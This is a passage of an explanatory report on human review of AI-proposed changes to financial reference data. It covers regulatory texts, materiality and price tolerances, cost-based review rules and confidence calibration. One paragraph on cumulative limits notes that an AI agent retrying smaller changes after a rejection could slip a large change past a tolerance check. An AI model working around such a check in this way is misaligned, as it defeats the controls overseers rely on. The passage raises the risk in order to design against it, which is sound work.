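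Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires financial institutions to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to software and other components of their IT systems. A supporting technical standard requires those who approve a change to be independent of those who request it or carry it out. An asset manager would need this approval to replace its language model or to alter the rule that sends proposals to analysts. The requirement does not cover each value that the approved software then writes into the security master.

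### International standards on risk data

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for national bank supervisors, published 14 principles on risk data, known as BCBS 239, in 2013. They are aimed at the world's largest banks and cover the data behind risk reports, which includes much reference data. Banks should use single identifiers or consistent names for legal entities, counterparties, customers and accounts. Business units that own the data should make sure staff enter it correctly and keep it current.

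Under the principles, banks should mostly automate the compiling of risk data, because manual work introduces errors, and should involve people where a task needs professional judgement. They must also document their manual processes and explain any workarounds. In the AI texts, by contrast, the person is mainly a safeguard against the machine's errors.

The difference arises partly because BCBS 239 dates from 2013, when automation mostly meant fixed rules that gave the same result each time, and typing was a common source of mistakes. A language model makes fewer typing errors but has to interpret the notice, a task the Basel Committee left to professional judgement. BCBS 239 therefore supports automatic updates more clearly for a postcode copied from a register than for a delisting date taken from an ambiguous announcement.

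The Basel Committee also expects banks to measure the accuracy of their data and to have plans for correcting poor data. This tests the final record, which depends on the quality of vendors' data as well as on reviewers' work, so a bank with excellent vendors could pass even if its reviewers caught nothing.

In May 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) published a guide on how it expects the banks it supervises to handle risk data. The guide creates no new law. It makes a bank's management body responsible for data governance. The ECB also expects banks to name owners for their data, check its quality from first entry to final report, and have an independent function validate the arrangements. A bank could meet these expectations while updating data automatically, provided that a named owner was responsible for the data and the checks worked.

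The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, addressed agentic AI in a June 2026 publication. Its publications do not legally bind countries or firms, so any duty to have a person approve a data change would have to come from national or EU rules.

### Accountability, evidence and effectiveness

These texts agree most on accountability and least on whether an institution must show that its reviewers catch errors.

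| Text | Who is accountable | Evidence of review | Whether reviewers must be shown to be effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | The bank | Validation, monitoring and documentation of covered models | No |
| US internal-control rules | Management | Yearly assessment, and records an auditor can test | Partly; auditors test the control but set no catch rate |
| Singapore guidelines | Board and senior management | Documented interventions, in the draft | The draft addresses automation bias and fatigue |
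| SAFR | Unchanged, since it creates no duties | A record at each decision | No duty |
| AI Act, high-risk systems only | Provider for the design, user for assigning competent people | System logs | Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias |
| BCBS 239 and the ECB guide | Board or management body | Documented processes and measures of data quality | No; banks measure the data |

An institution can keep a complete record of its approvals without learning much about their quality. A log can show that an analyst opened a delisting notice at 10:02 and approved the change at 10:03, but not whether the analyst noticed that the notice concerned only the London listing. The institution could test this directly by placing some deliberately wrong proposals in the queue, counting how many the analyst stopped, and removing the rest before they reached the approved record. SR 26-2, Article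 14 and BCBS 239 do not require such a test.

*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a reader's letter in The Business Times about banks' AI agents, makes a similar complaint. It argues that an institution should identify the risk a human checkpoint is meant to reduce and find out whether it does.

### Principles or fixed requirements

Supporters of broad principles can point to the variety of reference data. Approving the two million prices that the ECB's securities database received every day would have taken nearly 700 people working eight-hour days, at ten seconds per price. At that volume, people could not meet a duty to approve every change, or would meet it by clicking without reading.

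The letter in The Business Times also argues from cost, citing a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking AI customer-service agent. That percentage may not apply to data maintenance. The letter proposes making human approval depend on the effect on customers, the value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty, which would suit both customer service and data maintenance.

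Industry respondents to the MAS consultation also gave "strong support" to a principles-based approach that varies with risk, according to Benicia Tan. Many of them would have had to pay to comply with stricter rules, so their support is weak evidence that principles protect clients better. A principles-based approach can still be demanding. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters judged the draft less prescriptive than the AI Act but expected its detailed controls to require major compliance work.

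One argument for fixed requirements is that an institution that decides how many changes to review saves money by reviewing fewer. Another is that a supervisor will struggle to compare institutions that each chose their own tests. Compliance with BCBS 239 gives some support to these concerns. In 2023, ten years after publishing the principles, the Basel Committee reviewed 31 of the largest banks and found only two that fully complied with all the principles. But old and fragmented computer systems explain part of that record, and a stricter rule would not have replaced them.

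Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, has argued for firm limits on AI agents, asking why one should have looser boundaries than "a seasoned portfolio manager" (quoted in Tan Nai Lun, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). Applied to a security master, his argument would mean that if an experienced analyst's change needs a colleague's approval, an AI system's change needs a person's approval too. This is persuasive for a new bank account number, but less so for a dividend date that a vendor's feed could already have updated without anyone checking it.

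A fixed rule could also require evidence instead of approval. The rules for legal entity identifiers already do this for parent companies. A financial supervisor could require each institution to measure its accepted error rate and its reviewers' catch rate, and let it choose how much to review. Supervisors could then compare institutions without requiring anyone to approve two million prices.

Small institutions would find it difficult to measure how often their analysts catch wrong proposals. If a firm tests its analysts with 20 wrong proposals and they catch 16, the measured catch rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. The firm would need more test cases, or results pooled with other firms, before a supervisor could reasonably require a minimum catch rate.

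## How materiality and tolerance thresholds are set

Institutions often require human approval only for large changes to numerical fields. A small price change goes straight into the approved record, while a large one waits for an analyst. Setting the cut-off involves materiality, which concerns the consequences of an error, and tolerance, which concerns only how far a value differs from an expected one, such as yesterday's price or another vendor's.

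An error's materiality depends on its effect, which may not match its size. If a mistake doubles Tarn Valley's share price, the calculated value of a fund with 0.01% of its assets in the shares rises by only 0.01%. But a one-day error in the deadline for an offer can cost a client everything they would have gained by accepting it.

Software can measure the size of a proposed change immediately, but the consequences depend on who holds the security and how they use the record. An institution can therefore decide how large an error in its accounts, fund prices or reports would be material, then work back to a size of change that software can check for. Regulators have published guidance on judging whether an error is material in all three areas.

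### The 5% rule of thumb in company accounts

Many companies and auditors have treated an error below 5% of a reported figure as immaterial. The main American text on this practice, the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99, 1999), gives the example of a company whose errors together overstate its net income by 4%. Management and the auditor call the errors immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%.

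SEC staff accept a 5% threshold as a first step in judging whether an error is material, but write that "exclusive reliance" on any percentage has no basis in law or the accounting literature. An error is material if a reasonable person who knew the other facts would be substantially likely to find it important. A small error can therefore be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, increases managers' pay or conceals a breach of a loan agreement.

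For example, suppose a loan requires a company to hold investments worth at least £10 million. They are worth £9.98 million, but a wrong price in the security master raises the figure to £10.02 million. The error is only 0.4%, yet it hides a breach of the loan's terms. A price tolerance would probably let it through, because the software that checks prices doesn't take them into account.

The SEC staff also distinguish precisely measurable figures from estimates. A 1% difference from a stock exchange's closing price is clearly a mistake, but two competent valuers may easily differ by 1% on the value of an unlisted company.

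American companies must also keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", even where errors are immaterial. The staff write that insignificant errors from normal system operation generally do not breach this duty, and that companies need not spend heavily to correct small errors. But leaving a known error uncorrected is unlikely to be reasonable if the correction is cheap and quick. By the same reasoning, a tolerance can justify not reviewing a small change, but it cannot justify keeping a value that someone has already found to be wrong.

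SAB 99 gives staff views and is not a binding rule. A footnote in the version published in the Federal Register (1999) adds that it is not definitive guidance on materiality outside financial statements, so a data team cannot cite it as approval for a 5% price tolerance. Still, Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024) reported that experts saw no need to revise the guidance after 25 years.

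### Error thresholds for fund prices

Fund regulators are more willing to set fixed percentages. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF (2024), set them for errors in net asset value in Circular 24/856, which took effect on 1 January 2025. The circular describes net asset value as the closest possible approximation of a fund's real value. When an error reaches the threshold, the fund must notify the regulator, correct the affected values and ensure compensation for losses.

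| Type of fund | Threshold, as a share of net asset value |
|---|---|
| Money market | 0.20% |
| Bond or mixed, open to the public | 0.50% |
| Equity, open to the public | 1.00% |
| Mainly other assets, such as buildings, open to the public | 1.00%, though some funds may justify a higher figure |
| Reserved for professional or well-informed investors | Set by the fund after a documented analysis, up to 5% |

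Thresholds vary because some assets are harder to value than others and ordinary investors need more protection. The threshold for money market funds used to be 0.25%, according to EY.

Suppose a mixed fund is worth €100 per unit, but a wrong bond price causes it to publish €99.40. An investor who sells 1,000 units loses €600 and must be compensated, because the 0.6% error is above the 0.5% threshold. If the fund had published €99.60, the investor would have lost €400, but compensation would not have been compulsory. The CSSF explains that small errors do not justify long and costly procedures to correct past values and repay investors. The fund must still correct the source of the error, so the threshold is not an accuracy target for a security master.

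A fund may choose a stricter threshold, but the CSSF (2024) confirmed in a later set of answers that all the circular's duties, including notification, then apply at that level. A manager who wants an early warning at 0.1% should therefore keep it as an internal alert, separate from the fund's official threshold.

The United States has no equivalent table. Rule 2a-4 under the Investment Company Act lets a fund leave certain accrued income and expenses out of its net asset value if they total less than one cent per share. One cent is 0.1% of a $10 share but 0.01% of a $100 share. For errors in general, American funds commonly follow an industry practice of recalculating investors' purchases and sales once an error reaches 0.5% of net asset value.

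### Significant errors in derivatives reports

EU rules on derivatives reporting count wrong reports instead of money. Firms send details of their derivatives to central databases called trade repositories, and must notify their regulator of significant errors. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains how to identify these in guidelines that the CSSF annexed to one of its circulars. An error affects a significant number of reports if the count exceeds both a fixed minimum and a percentage of the firm's average monthly reports over the past year. ESMA illustrates the test with these figures:

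| Average reports per month | Fixed minimum | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 100 | 20% |
| 100,000 to under 1 million | 20,000 | 15% |
| 1 million or more | 150,000 | 10% |

A firm that sends 300 reports a month would have a threshold of 100, one that sends 50,000 would have a threshold of 10,000, and one that sends two million would have a threshold of 200,000. The fixed minimums stop the threshold from falling when a firm moves into a higher band. For a firm just below 100,000 reports, 20% is almost 20,000, which is the minimum in the next band.

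Firms apply the test separately to trade reports, valuations and margin updates, as ESMA's *Assessment of significance for the purpose of the Error and Omission Notifications* (2025) confirmed. If a firm sends 10,000 trade reports and 90,000 valuations a month, and 3,000 of the trade reports are wrong, the errors affect 30% of its trade reports and it must notify its regulator. Combining the two categories would lower the share to 3%.

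For errors that do not cause a trade repository to reject a report, ESMA also considers the kind of error, and its list includes wrong parties, amounts, currencies and dates. But the firm must still apply the numerical test. One of the UBS errors described earlier, a single wrong identifier code, produced 34,055 incorrect reports under a different reporting regime. At a firm that sends a million derivatives reports a month, an error of that size would be well below the threshold of 150,000.

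ESMA uses another cut-off when it passes data to national regulators. It shares details of firms responsible for at least 1% of all incorrect reports in the EU, according to its *Data quality dashboard for EMIR REFIT* (2025). This identifies the firms that add most to the total, but it can miss a small firm that gets most of its reports wrong.

The UK has no numerical threshold. Deloitte's *EMIR REFIT* explains that firms must notify the FCA of "material" errors and judge for themselves what is material, taking account of their size, nature and complexity. A firm can therefore treat one badly wrong contract value as material, but two similar firms may reach different decisions about the same error. Deloitte suggests that firms subject to both UK and EU rules consider combining ESMA's calculation with a judgement about the kind of error.

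### From a fund threshold to a price tolerance

A wrong price changes a fund's value by the holding's share of the fund multiplied by the percentage error in the price. With a 0.5% fund threshold, a holding that makes up 2% of the fund can reach the threshold alone only if its price is wrong by at least 25% (0.5% ÷ 2%). The minimum error is 6.25% for an 8% holding and 500% for a 0.1% holding, where the recorded price would have to be six times the true one.

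A security master usually serves many funds, so the largest holding determines the limit. If Tarn Valley makes up 2% of one fund and 8% of another, a 6.25% error is enough to breach the second fund's threshold.

These figures are too generous to use directly as tolerances, partly because a tolerance limits the difference from an expected value, which may be wrong. Suppose the expected value is yesterday's price of £2.00, the correct price today is £1.90 and the AI system proposes £2.08. The proposal differs from yesterday's price by 4%, so it passes a 5% tolerance, but it is about 9.5% too high.

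Errors also add up. Ten holdings that each make up 2% of a fund account for 20% of its value. If all ten prices are too high by 2.5%, the fund's value is too high by 0.5%, which reaches the threshold. Each error is a tenth of the 25% error that one holding would need to reach the threshold alone, and all ten could pass a 5% tolerance.

If the ten errors were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, they would partly cancel out and typically move the fund by about 0.16%. The chance of all ten going in the same direction would be about 0.2%. But errors in reference data often have a common cause. One wrong exchange rate affects every holding in that currency, and a language model that misreads one bond's price convention may misread it for similar bonds too.

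### Cumulative limits

The CSSF requires funds to treat uncorrected errors that are each below the threshold as significant if their combined effect reaches it, whether they happen at the same time or one after another. In SAB 99, the SEC staff similarly tell companies to consider the combined effect of errors, including small ones that build up over several years.

Applying the fund's threshold to every price can control the total error without a separate limit. If no price is wrong by more than 0.5%, pricing errors cannot make the value of a fund that has not borrowed to invest wrong by more than 0.5%. EU rules for some money market funds use tight limits of this kind. The fund may value certain short-term assets at cost, adjusted gradually towards their repayment value, only if the result is within 0.1% of each asset's market-based price. It may deal at a constant unit price only while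 that price is within 0.2% of the fund's market-based value. These limits work because the assets' prices barely move. Ordinary shares often move by 1% or 2% in a day, so a 0.5% tolerance would send most of them to a reviewer.

An equity fund therefore needs a wider tolerance for each price and a separate limit on the total difference across the fund. Software can take the difference between each unreviewed price and a second source, multiply it by the holding's share of the fund, and add up the results. If the total reaches 0.2%, for example, the prices that contribute most go to an analyst. The calculation should not use the day's price movements, because a 1% rise in the market would exceed the limit even if every price were correct.

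The software should add up the differences both with and without their signs. Ten prices that are too high can cancel out ten that are too low and leave the fund's value correct. If an analyst then corrects only the high prices, the fund's value becomes too low. SAB 99 similarly warns that overstated revenue in a company's accounts is misleading even if overstated expenses cancel its effect on profit.

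A large change can also get through if it is split into smaller ones. Suppose the tolerance is 5% from the previous value and someone wants to raise a £2.00 price to £2.60. The software would stop a single 30% change but allow six changes of less than 5% each. Someone might split a change to commit fraud, but an AI agent that retries with smaller amounts after a rejection could do the same without anyone intending it.

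To prevent this, the software can also compare each proposal with the last value that a person or independent source confirmed. If the confirmed price is £2.00 and the cumulative tolerance is 10%, the third step of nearly 5% goes to an analyst. A share can rise by 30% in a month, so the institution needs to confirm new prices regularly. Otherwise, correct changes will keep going to analysts.

### Price checks by asset class

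The source of the expected value depends on the asset. Software can compare a listed share's price with its last closing price and a market index. Many bonds trade rarely, so another vendor's price or the prices of similar bonds may be a better guide. For a derivative, software can compare the value with a model or the other party's valuation. For a private company, the best test may come only when someone buys or sells a stake.

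Firms rarely publish their thresholds. Private Funds CFO's *Backtesting to satisfy SEC valuation rule* describes one investment adviser whose staff look into a security if its price is off by, say, 5% or 10% over time. American stock exchanges publish trading limits, which show how a tolerance can vary by type of share, though they are not designed for checking data. For shares priced above $3, the exchanges generally block trades more than 5% from the average price of the past five minutes for large companies, and more than 10% from it for smaller ones.

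A record of why an analyst overrode a price helps show whether the valuation method or the tolerance needs to change. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of securities regulators, proposed such records in *Valuing Collective Investment Schemes (CIS)* (2025). It also proposed that an independent party review overrides, and that repeated overrides for one asset lead to a review of the valuation method. The proposals were part of a consultation, and IOSCO published its final recommendations on 1 June 2026, according to CSSF's *IOSCO publishes Final report on Valuing Collective Investment Schemes (CIS)* (2026).

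### Unchanged prices

A tolerance based on yesterday's price never stops an unchanged price, because the difference is zero. Tarn Valley's last day of trading in London is Friday 17 April. If the security master keeps repeating that day's closing price, the price will pass the check every day.

A separate check can count the days since a price last changed. With a limit of three working days, Tarn Valley's price would go to an analyst on Wednesday 22 April. The limit should be longer for a bond that rarely trades, since its price may correctly stay the same for a week. For derivatives, EU rules require trade repositories to identify open contracts whose latest valuation is more than 14 days old. Missing updates are common. Cappitech's *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats* reports that 16.19% of open derivatives lacked an updated valuation at the end of 2024,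 down from nearly 30% in mid-2024.

A price can become outdated within hours, so a limit on days unchanged is not enough. IOSCO calls a valuation stale if it does not accurately reflect the most recent information that the valuer should use. It says a new valuation may be needed after events such as results announced after the market closes, fraud at a private company or a large market move between valuation dates. An institution could use such events to trigger reviews, for example by sending an unchanged price to an analyst on the day of a profit warning.

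### Fields with no small errors

Percentage tolerances don't work for identifiers, currencies, dates and account numbers, so these fields need their own rules. For example, if one digit of an account number is wrong, the payment may go to someone else even though the other digits are correct.

| Field | Why a small difference can matter | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| ISIN or LEI | One different character can point to another security or company | Validate the check digits and match the name and type to an official source |
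| Currency | Reading 310 pence as £310 makes a price 100 times too high | Require an exact match with the exchange or contract |
| Record date | One day can change who receives a dividend | Require an exact match with the source notice |
| Account number | One digit can send money to the wrong account | Require approval and a call-back for every change |

Check digits, which are calculated from the rest of a code, catch most typing errors but cannot show that a valid code belongs to the right company. For example, a language model can mistakenly give a parent company's valid LEI instead of its subsidiary's.

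The harm from a wrong date does not grow steadily with the number of days it is off. Moving a bond's maturity by one day may barely change its value, while moving an election deadline by one day can make a client miss the offer. An institution could allow a small difference when it uses a date only for an approximate valuation, but require an exact match when the date determines someone's rights.

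### Volatile markets

Fixed tolerances produce far more alerts when markets become volatile. Suppose an institution checks 2,000 share prices a day with a 5% tolerance. If daily movements follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5%, about two correct prices will exceed the tolerance each day. If the standard deviation rises to 4%, about 420 will. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 35 hours. Large movements are more common in real markets than in this model, so even calm days would usually bring more than two alerts.

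Trading limits on American exchanges showed a similar effect on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply and the exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded products.

An institution can instead scale its tolerance to recent volatility. In the example, 5% is 3.3 times the normal standard deviation, so the tolerance would rise to about 13% in the volatile market. That would reduce the alerts to about two again, but an error of 10% could now pass without an alert. Volatility estimates also take time to adjust, so the tolerance is still narrow on the first day of a crash and may stay too wide for weeks afterwards.

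Comparing each share with a benchmark avoids some of these problems. If the market falls by 8% and a share that usually moves with it falls by 9%, the unexplained difference is only one percentage point. If the share's recorded price doesn't change, the difference is eight points and the price goes to an analyst. A benchmark can catch outdated prices that a comparison with yesterday's value would miss. It works less well when news affects only one company, or when one faulty feed supplies both the share price and the benchmark.

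Neither method changes what is material. The CSSF sets higher thresholds for some types of fund, but does not raise them on volatile days. An institution can therefore let its price tolerances widen in a volatile market while keeping the same limit on the total effect on each fund. A 10% price difference in a holding that makes up 0.1% of a fund could then pass, while the same difference in one that makes up 5% would go to an analyst because it could change the fund's value by 0.5%.

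### Testing a tolerance on past changes

An institution can test a tolerance by applying it to past proposals whose correct values it now knows. It counts how many alerts the tolerance would have raised, how many of those alerts were for real errors, and how many errors would have passed without an alert. The invented results below are for 20,000 proposed price changes, 60 of which were known to be wrong.

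| Tolerance | Alerts | True errors among them | Errors missed | Share of alerts that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,200 | 54 | 6 | 4.5% |
| 5% | 240 | 42 | 18 | 17.5% |
| 10% | 50 | 30 | 30 | 60% |

Reducing the tolerance from 10% to 5% finds 12 more errors but produces 190 more alerts, or about 16 for each extra error. Reducing it again to 2% finds another 12 errors, with 80 more alerts for each. Whether the extra alerts are worthwhile depends on the cost of a review and the harm from an error. Any threshold on an AI system's confidence in its proposals depends on the same two factors.

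The test should also calculate the effect of the missed errors on each fund, because their number does not measure how much harm they would have caused. Twelve 4% errors in the same direction, each in a holding that makes up 0.1% of a fund, change the fund's value by about 0.05%, while one 4% error in a holding that makes up 10% changes it by 0.4%.

The test needs the AI system's original proposed values, because the approved record may contain only the corrected ones. Old errors from vendor feeds are a poor substitute, because a language model's errors tend to look more plausible. An institution also has to distinguish errors from later revisions. The CSSF presumes that a fund's value is correct if the fund applied its rules consistently and in good faith to reliable, up-to-date information available at the time.

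The past changes should cover both calm and turbulent periods, since a tolerance that works in a quiet year may overwhelm reviewers in a crash. A compliance expert quoted by Private Funds CFO recommends covering both for testing valuations, and it matters at least as much for tolerances. The institution should also choose the tolerance using one period and test it on another, or it may pick one that suits only the first.

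Past data probably understates the number of missed errors, because people are less likely to discover errors in changes that nobody reviewed. Checking a random sample of those changes can show how large the gap might be. With a 2% tolerance, 18,800 of the changes in the example would have passed without an alert. If an analyst checks 500 of them against the original sources and finds no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. That would mean about 113 wrong prices, almost twice the 60 errors the institution already knew about.

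## When a review is worth its cost

A proposed change is worth sending to an analyst if the review prevents more loss than it costs. That depends on how likely the proposed value is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how often the analyst would notice it. An institution can use decision theory to combine these quantities into a rule for deciding where to send each change.

### The review rule

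Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives such a rule for values that software reads from financial documents. Let q be the probability that a value is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that the value is still wrong after the review. Accepting the value immediately has an expected loss of (1 − q)L. Reviewing it costs c and leaves an expected loss of rL. Review is therefore cheaper when

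c + rL < (1 − q)L

Dividing by L and rearranging gives Lonkar's condition:

q < 1 − r − c/L

If the right-hand side is zero or negative, review is never worth its cost, however doubtful the value is. This happens, for example, when a review costs more than the error it might prevent.

With a perfect reviewer, r is zero, and a review is worth its cost whenever the probability of an error exceeds c/L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces this simpler version to work by Murphy in 1977. In its example, an answer with a 30% chance of being faulty should go to a reviewer if the review costs 20% of the loss it could prevent, but not if it costs 40%.

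Real reviewers leave errors in two ways, by missing wrong values and by rejecting right ones. Let d be the catch rate and f the wrongful-rejection rate, which is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer rejects. If each wrongful rejection also costs L, then r = (1 − q)(1 − d) + qf. Putting this into Lonkar's condition shows that review pays when

(1 − q)dL > c + qfL

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents. The right side is the cost of the review plus the expected loss from wrongful rejections.

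Suppose the AI system proposes a delisting date with a 98% chance of being right. An error would cost $1,000, a review costs $5, and the analyst never rejects a correct date. If the analyst catches half of all wrong dates, the expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $10, so the review pays. If the analyst catches only a fifth of them, the benefit is $4 and the review costs more than it saves. The break-even catch rate is 25%. Two institutions with the same AI system and the same potential losses could therefore be right to make opposite decisions about review if their analysts catch errors at different rates.

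Even rare wrongful rejections can cancel the benefit of a review, because correct proposals far outnumber wrong ones. In the example there are 49 correct dates for every wrong one. If the analyst who catches half the errors also rejects 1% of correct dates, those rejections add an expected loss of $9.80. The review costs $14.80 in total and prevents only $10 of losses. The institution should use a smaller loss for a wrongful rejection if it does less damage than a wrong acceptance, for instance because the system proposes the same date again the next morning.

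When a reviewer's decision replaces the model's, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases reviewed. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) study this kind of review in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, using a model that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. The model was right on about 93% of the days that their method sent for review. In simulations, a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

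A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still save money if one kind of error costs much more than the other. Suppose an AI system reports that a share is still listed, with a 5% chance of being wrong. Missing a delisting costs $1,000, wrongly recording one costs $30, and a review costs $10. Accepting the report without review has an expected cost of $50. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes is $7.85, which brings the total with the review to $17.85. The reviewer is wrong twice as often as the model, but nearly all of the reviewer's mistakes are wrongly recorded delistings, which cost only $30 each.

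### Why one threshold cannot suit all fields

If reviewers never reject correct values, an institution should accept a value automatically when the probability that it is correct is at least 1 − c/(dL). The invented figures below show how much this threshold varies.

| Field | Loss from an error | Cost of review | Catch rate | Accept automatically from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent in a company name | $2 | $5 | 50% | Any probability |
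| Postcode | $20 | $2 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Delisting date | $1,000 | $5 | 50% | 99% |
| Supplier's bank account | $50,000 | $25 | 90% | 99.94% |

A single threshold of 99% would make analysts review postcodes that are 95% likely to be right, which costs more than it saves. It would also accept without review a bank account number with a 0.5% chance of being wrong, although a $25 review would prevent an expected loss of $225.

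Lonkar offers theory without data, so each institution has to estimate its own losses, review costs and catch rates. The loss is probably the hardest to estimate. A data team that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm from a wrong election deadline, because the client who misses the offer bears most of it. The cost of review should also include the harm from delaying correct changes.

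The rule also relies on averages, so it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million like a certain loss of $1,000, though the larger loss might ruin a small firm. Lonkar therefore adds a maximum error rate for each critical kind of field, such as amounts and identifiers. The institution looks for the lowest-cost threshold that keeps all these error rates within their limits. If no threshold does, the system does not qualify for automatic processing, and the institution should not relax the limits after seeing the results.

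### Calibration

The probability that a value is right usually has to come from the AI system's confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that 98% of values with a score of 0.98 are correct. Suppose a system gives delisting dates a score of 0.995 but only 95% of them are right. With a threshold of 99%, the institution would accept them all without review, at an expected loss of $50 each. Sending them to the analyst who catches half of all errors would reduce the expected cost to $30 each, including $5 for the review.

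An institution can check calibration by grouping past proposals by score and comparing each group's average score with the share of its proposals that were correct. Expected calibration error is the average gap between these two figures, weighted by group size. The Brier score, which needs no groups, is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct value and 0 for a wrong one. Lonkar warns that expected calibration error depends on how the tester draws the groups, and that a good overall figure can hide poor calibration for one kind of field.

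The institution also has to check the score at the level where it makes the decision. If a record has five fields, each independently 98% likely to be right, the chance that the whole record is right is only about 90%.

A calibrated score can still be useless for routing. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but right and wrong answers have the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

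A useful score must therefore also rank right values above wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, tested two models' stated confidence in values they had read from invoices and advertising order forms. The AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.74. Scoring each value by how often a model's answers agreed over five attempts was no better overall, because the models often repeated the same wrong value.

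A more capable model does not necessarily give more reliable confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. An institution should therefore recheck its thresholds whenever a vendor updates the model.

Better ranking does not always lower the cost of decisions either. Yu and colleagues combined six kinds of signal to estimate the model's risk of error, which raised the AUROC to 0.889, from 0.869 for confidence alone. But they had only 1,195 examples for estimating risks near a 1% cut-off, and the method sent 44% of days for review. A rule based on confidence alone sent 31% and cost about a quarter less.

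### Coverage and accepted error rate

In selective classification, a model decides only the cases in which its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. Each threshold gives a different combination of coverage (the share of cases the model decides) and accepted error rate. The invented figures below are for 10,000 proposed delisting dates, some of them wrong.

| Threshold | Accepted automatically | Wrong among them | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
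|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9,500 | 171 | 95% | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 8,000 | 64 | 80% | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 15 | 50% | 0.3% |

If a wrong value causes a $1,000 loss and a $5 review catches half of the errors, review saves more than it costs for any group in which more than 1% of values are wrong. At a threshold of 0.95, 0.8% of accepted dates are wrong, but reviewing some of them would still save money. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would send 3,000 more dates to analysts, and 49 of those (1.6%) are wrong. Reviewing them would cost $15,000 and prevent about $24,500 of losses. Reviewing the remaining 5,000 would cost $25,000 and prevent only about $7,500. An institution should therefore look at the error rate among the cases nearest the threshold, because the average for all accepted cases includes many that are much safer.

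Raising a threshold never increases coverage, but Lonkar points out that it does not always lower the error rate among accepted values. A language model may assign high confidence to values from a standard notice format that it consistently misreads. A stricter threshold then removes correct values from the accepted group and keeps the misread ones.

As with a price tolerance, the institution should choose the threshold using one set of past cases and test it on another. Lonkar recommends running that test only once.

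### Two thresholds for matching records

Before an AI system can update a record, it has to work out which company or security a notice refers to. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses such decisions with two thresholds. Software accepts a match if its probability is above the upper threshold and rejects it if the probability is below the lower one, and a person reviews everything in between.

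If a false match and a missed match cost the same, reviewers should start with the pairs whose chance of matching is closest to 50%, where software is most likely to choose wrongly. But the costs often differ. Suppose a false match costs $1,000 because it changes the wrong company's record, a missed match costs $50, and a review costs $5 and is always right. Software should then accept a match only if its probability is at least 99.5% (1 − 5/1,000) and reject it if the probability is below 10% (5/50). A person should review the pairs in between, including one with a 90% chance of matching.

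Yu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to predictions of river temperature. In their main scenario, missing a dangerously warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm costs three times as much as a review. If the reviewer never makes mistakes, a review is worth its cost when a prediction that the water is safe has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, or when a prediction that it is too warm has more than a 33% chance.

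Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases in which most scores were near 0 or 1, as in their own record-matching system. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of accepted matches that are right with the share of true matches found. With 20% of cases reviewed, the best thresholds gave an F1 of about 0.93, and further reviews added progressively less.

They also applied the method to scores from their real system and estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs under review. But they did not know which pairs truly matched, so they calculated this estimate from the scores, assuming that the scores were calibrated and that the reviewer made no mistakes. An overconfident system would produce an equally good estimate.

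Automatic rejection can also keep needed changes out of a security master. If software wrongly rejects the match between a delisting notice and Tarn Valley's London listing, no analyst sees the change. The institution would need to check a sample of rejected matches as well as accepted ones.

### Conformal risk control

A threshold that kept errors below a limit in past data may not do so in new data, because the past sample may have contained unusually few errors. Zhou and Wang (2026) measured how often this happens in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*. They chose thresholds that kept the error rate among accepted cases within 5% on 200 synthetic examples, then tested them on 5,000 more. On the new examples, that rate exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were in the data.

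Conformal risk control adds a correction for chance. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that an institution could apply to proposed changes as follows:

1. Collect n past proposals whose correct values are known.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong proposals that it would have accepted.
3. Add one to the count and divide by n + 1.
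4. Choose the lowest threshold for which the result is within the limit.

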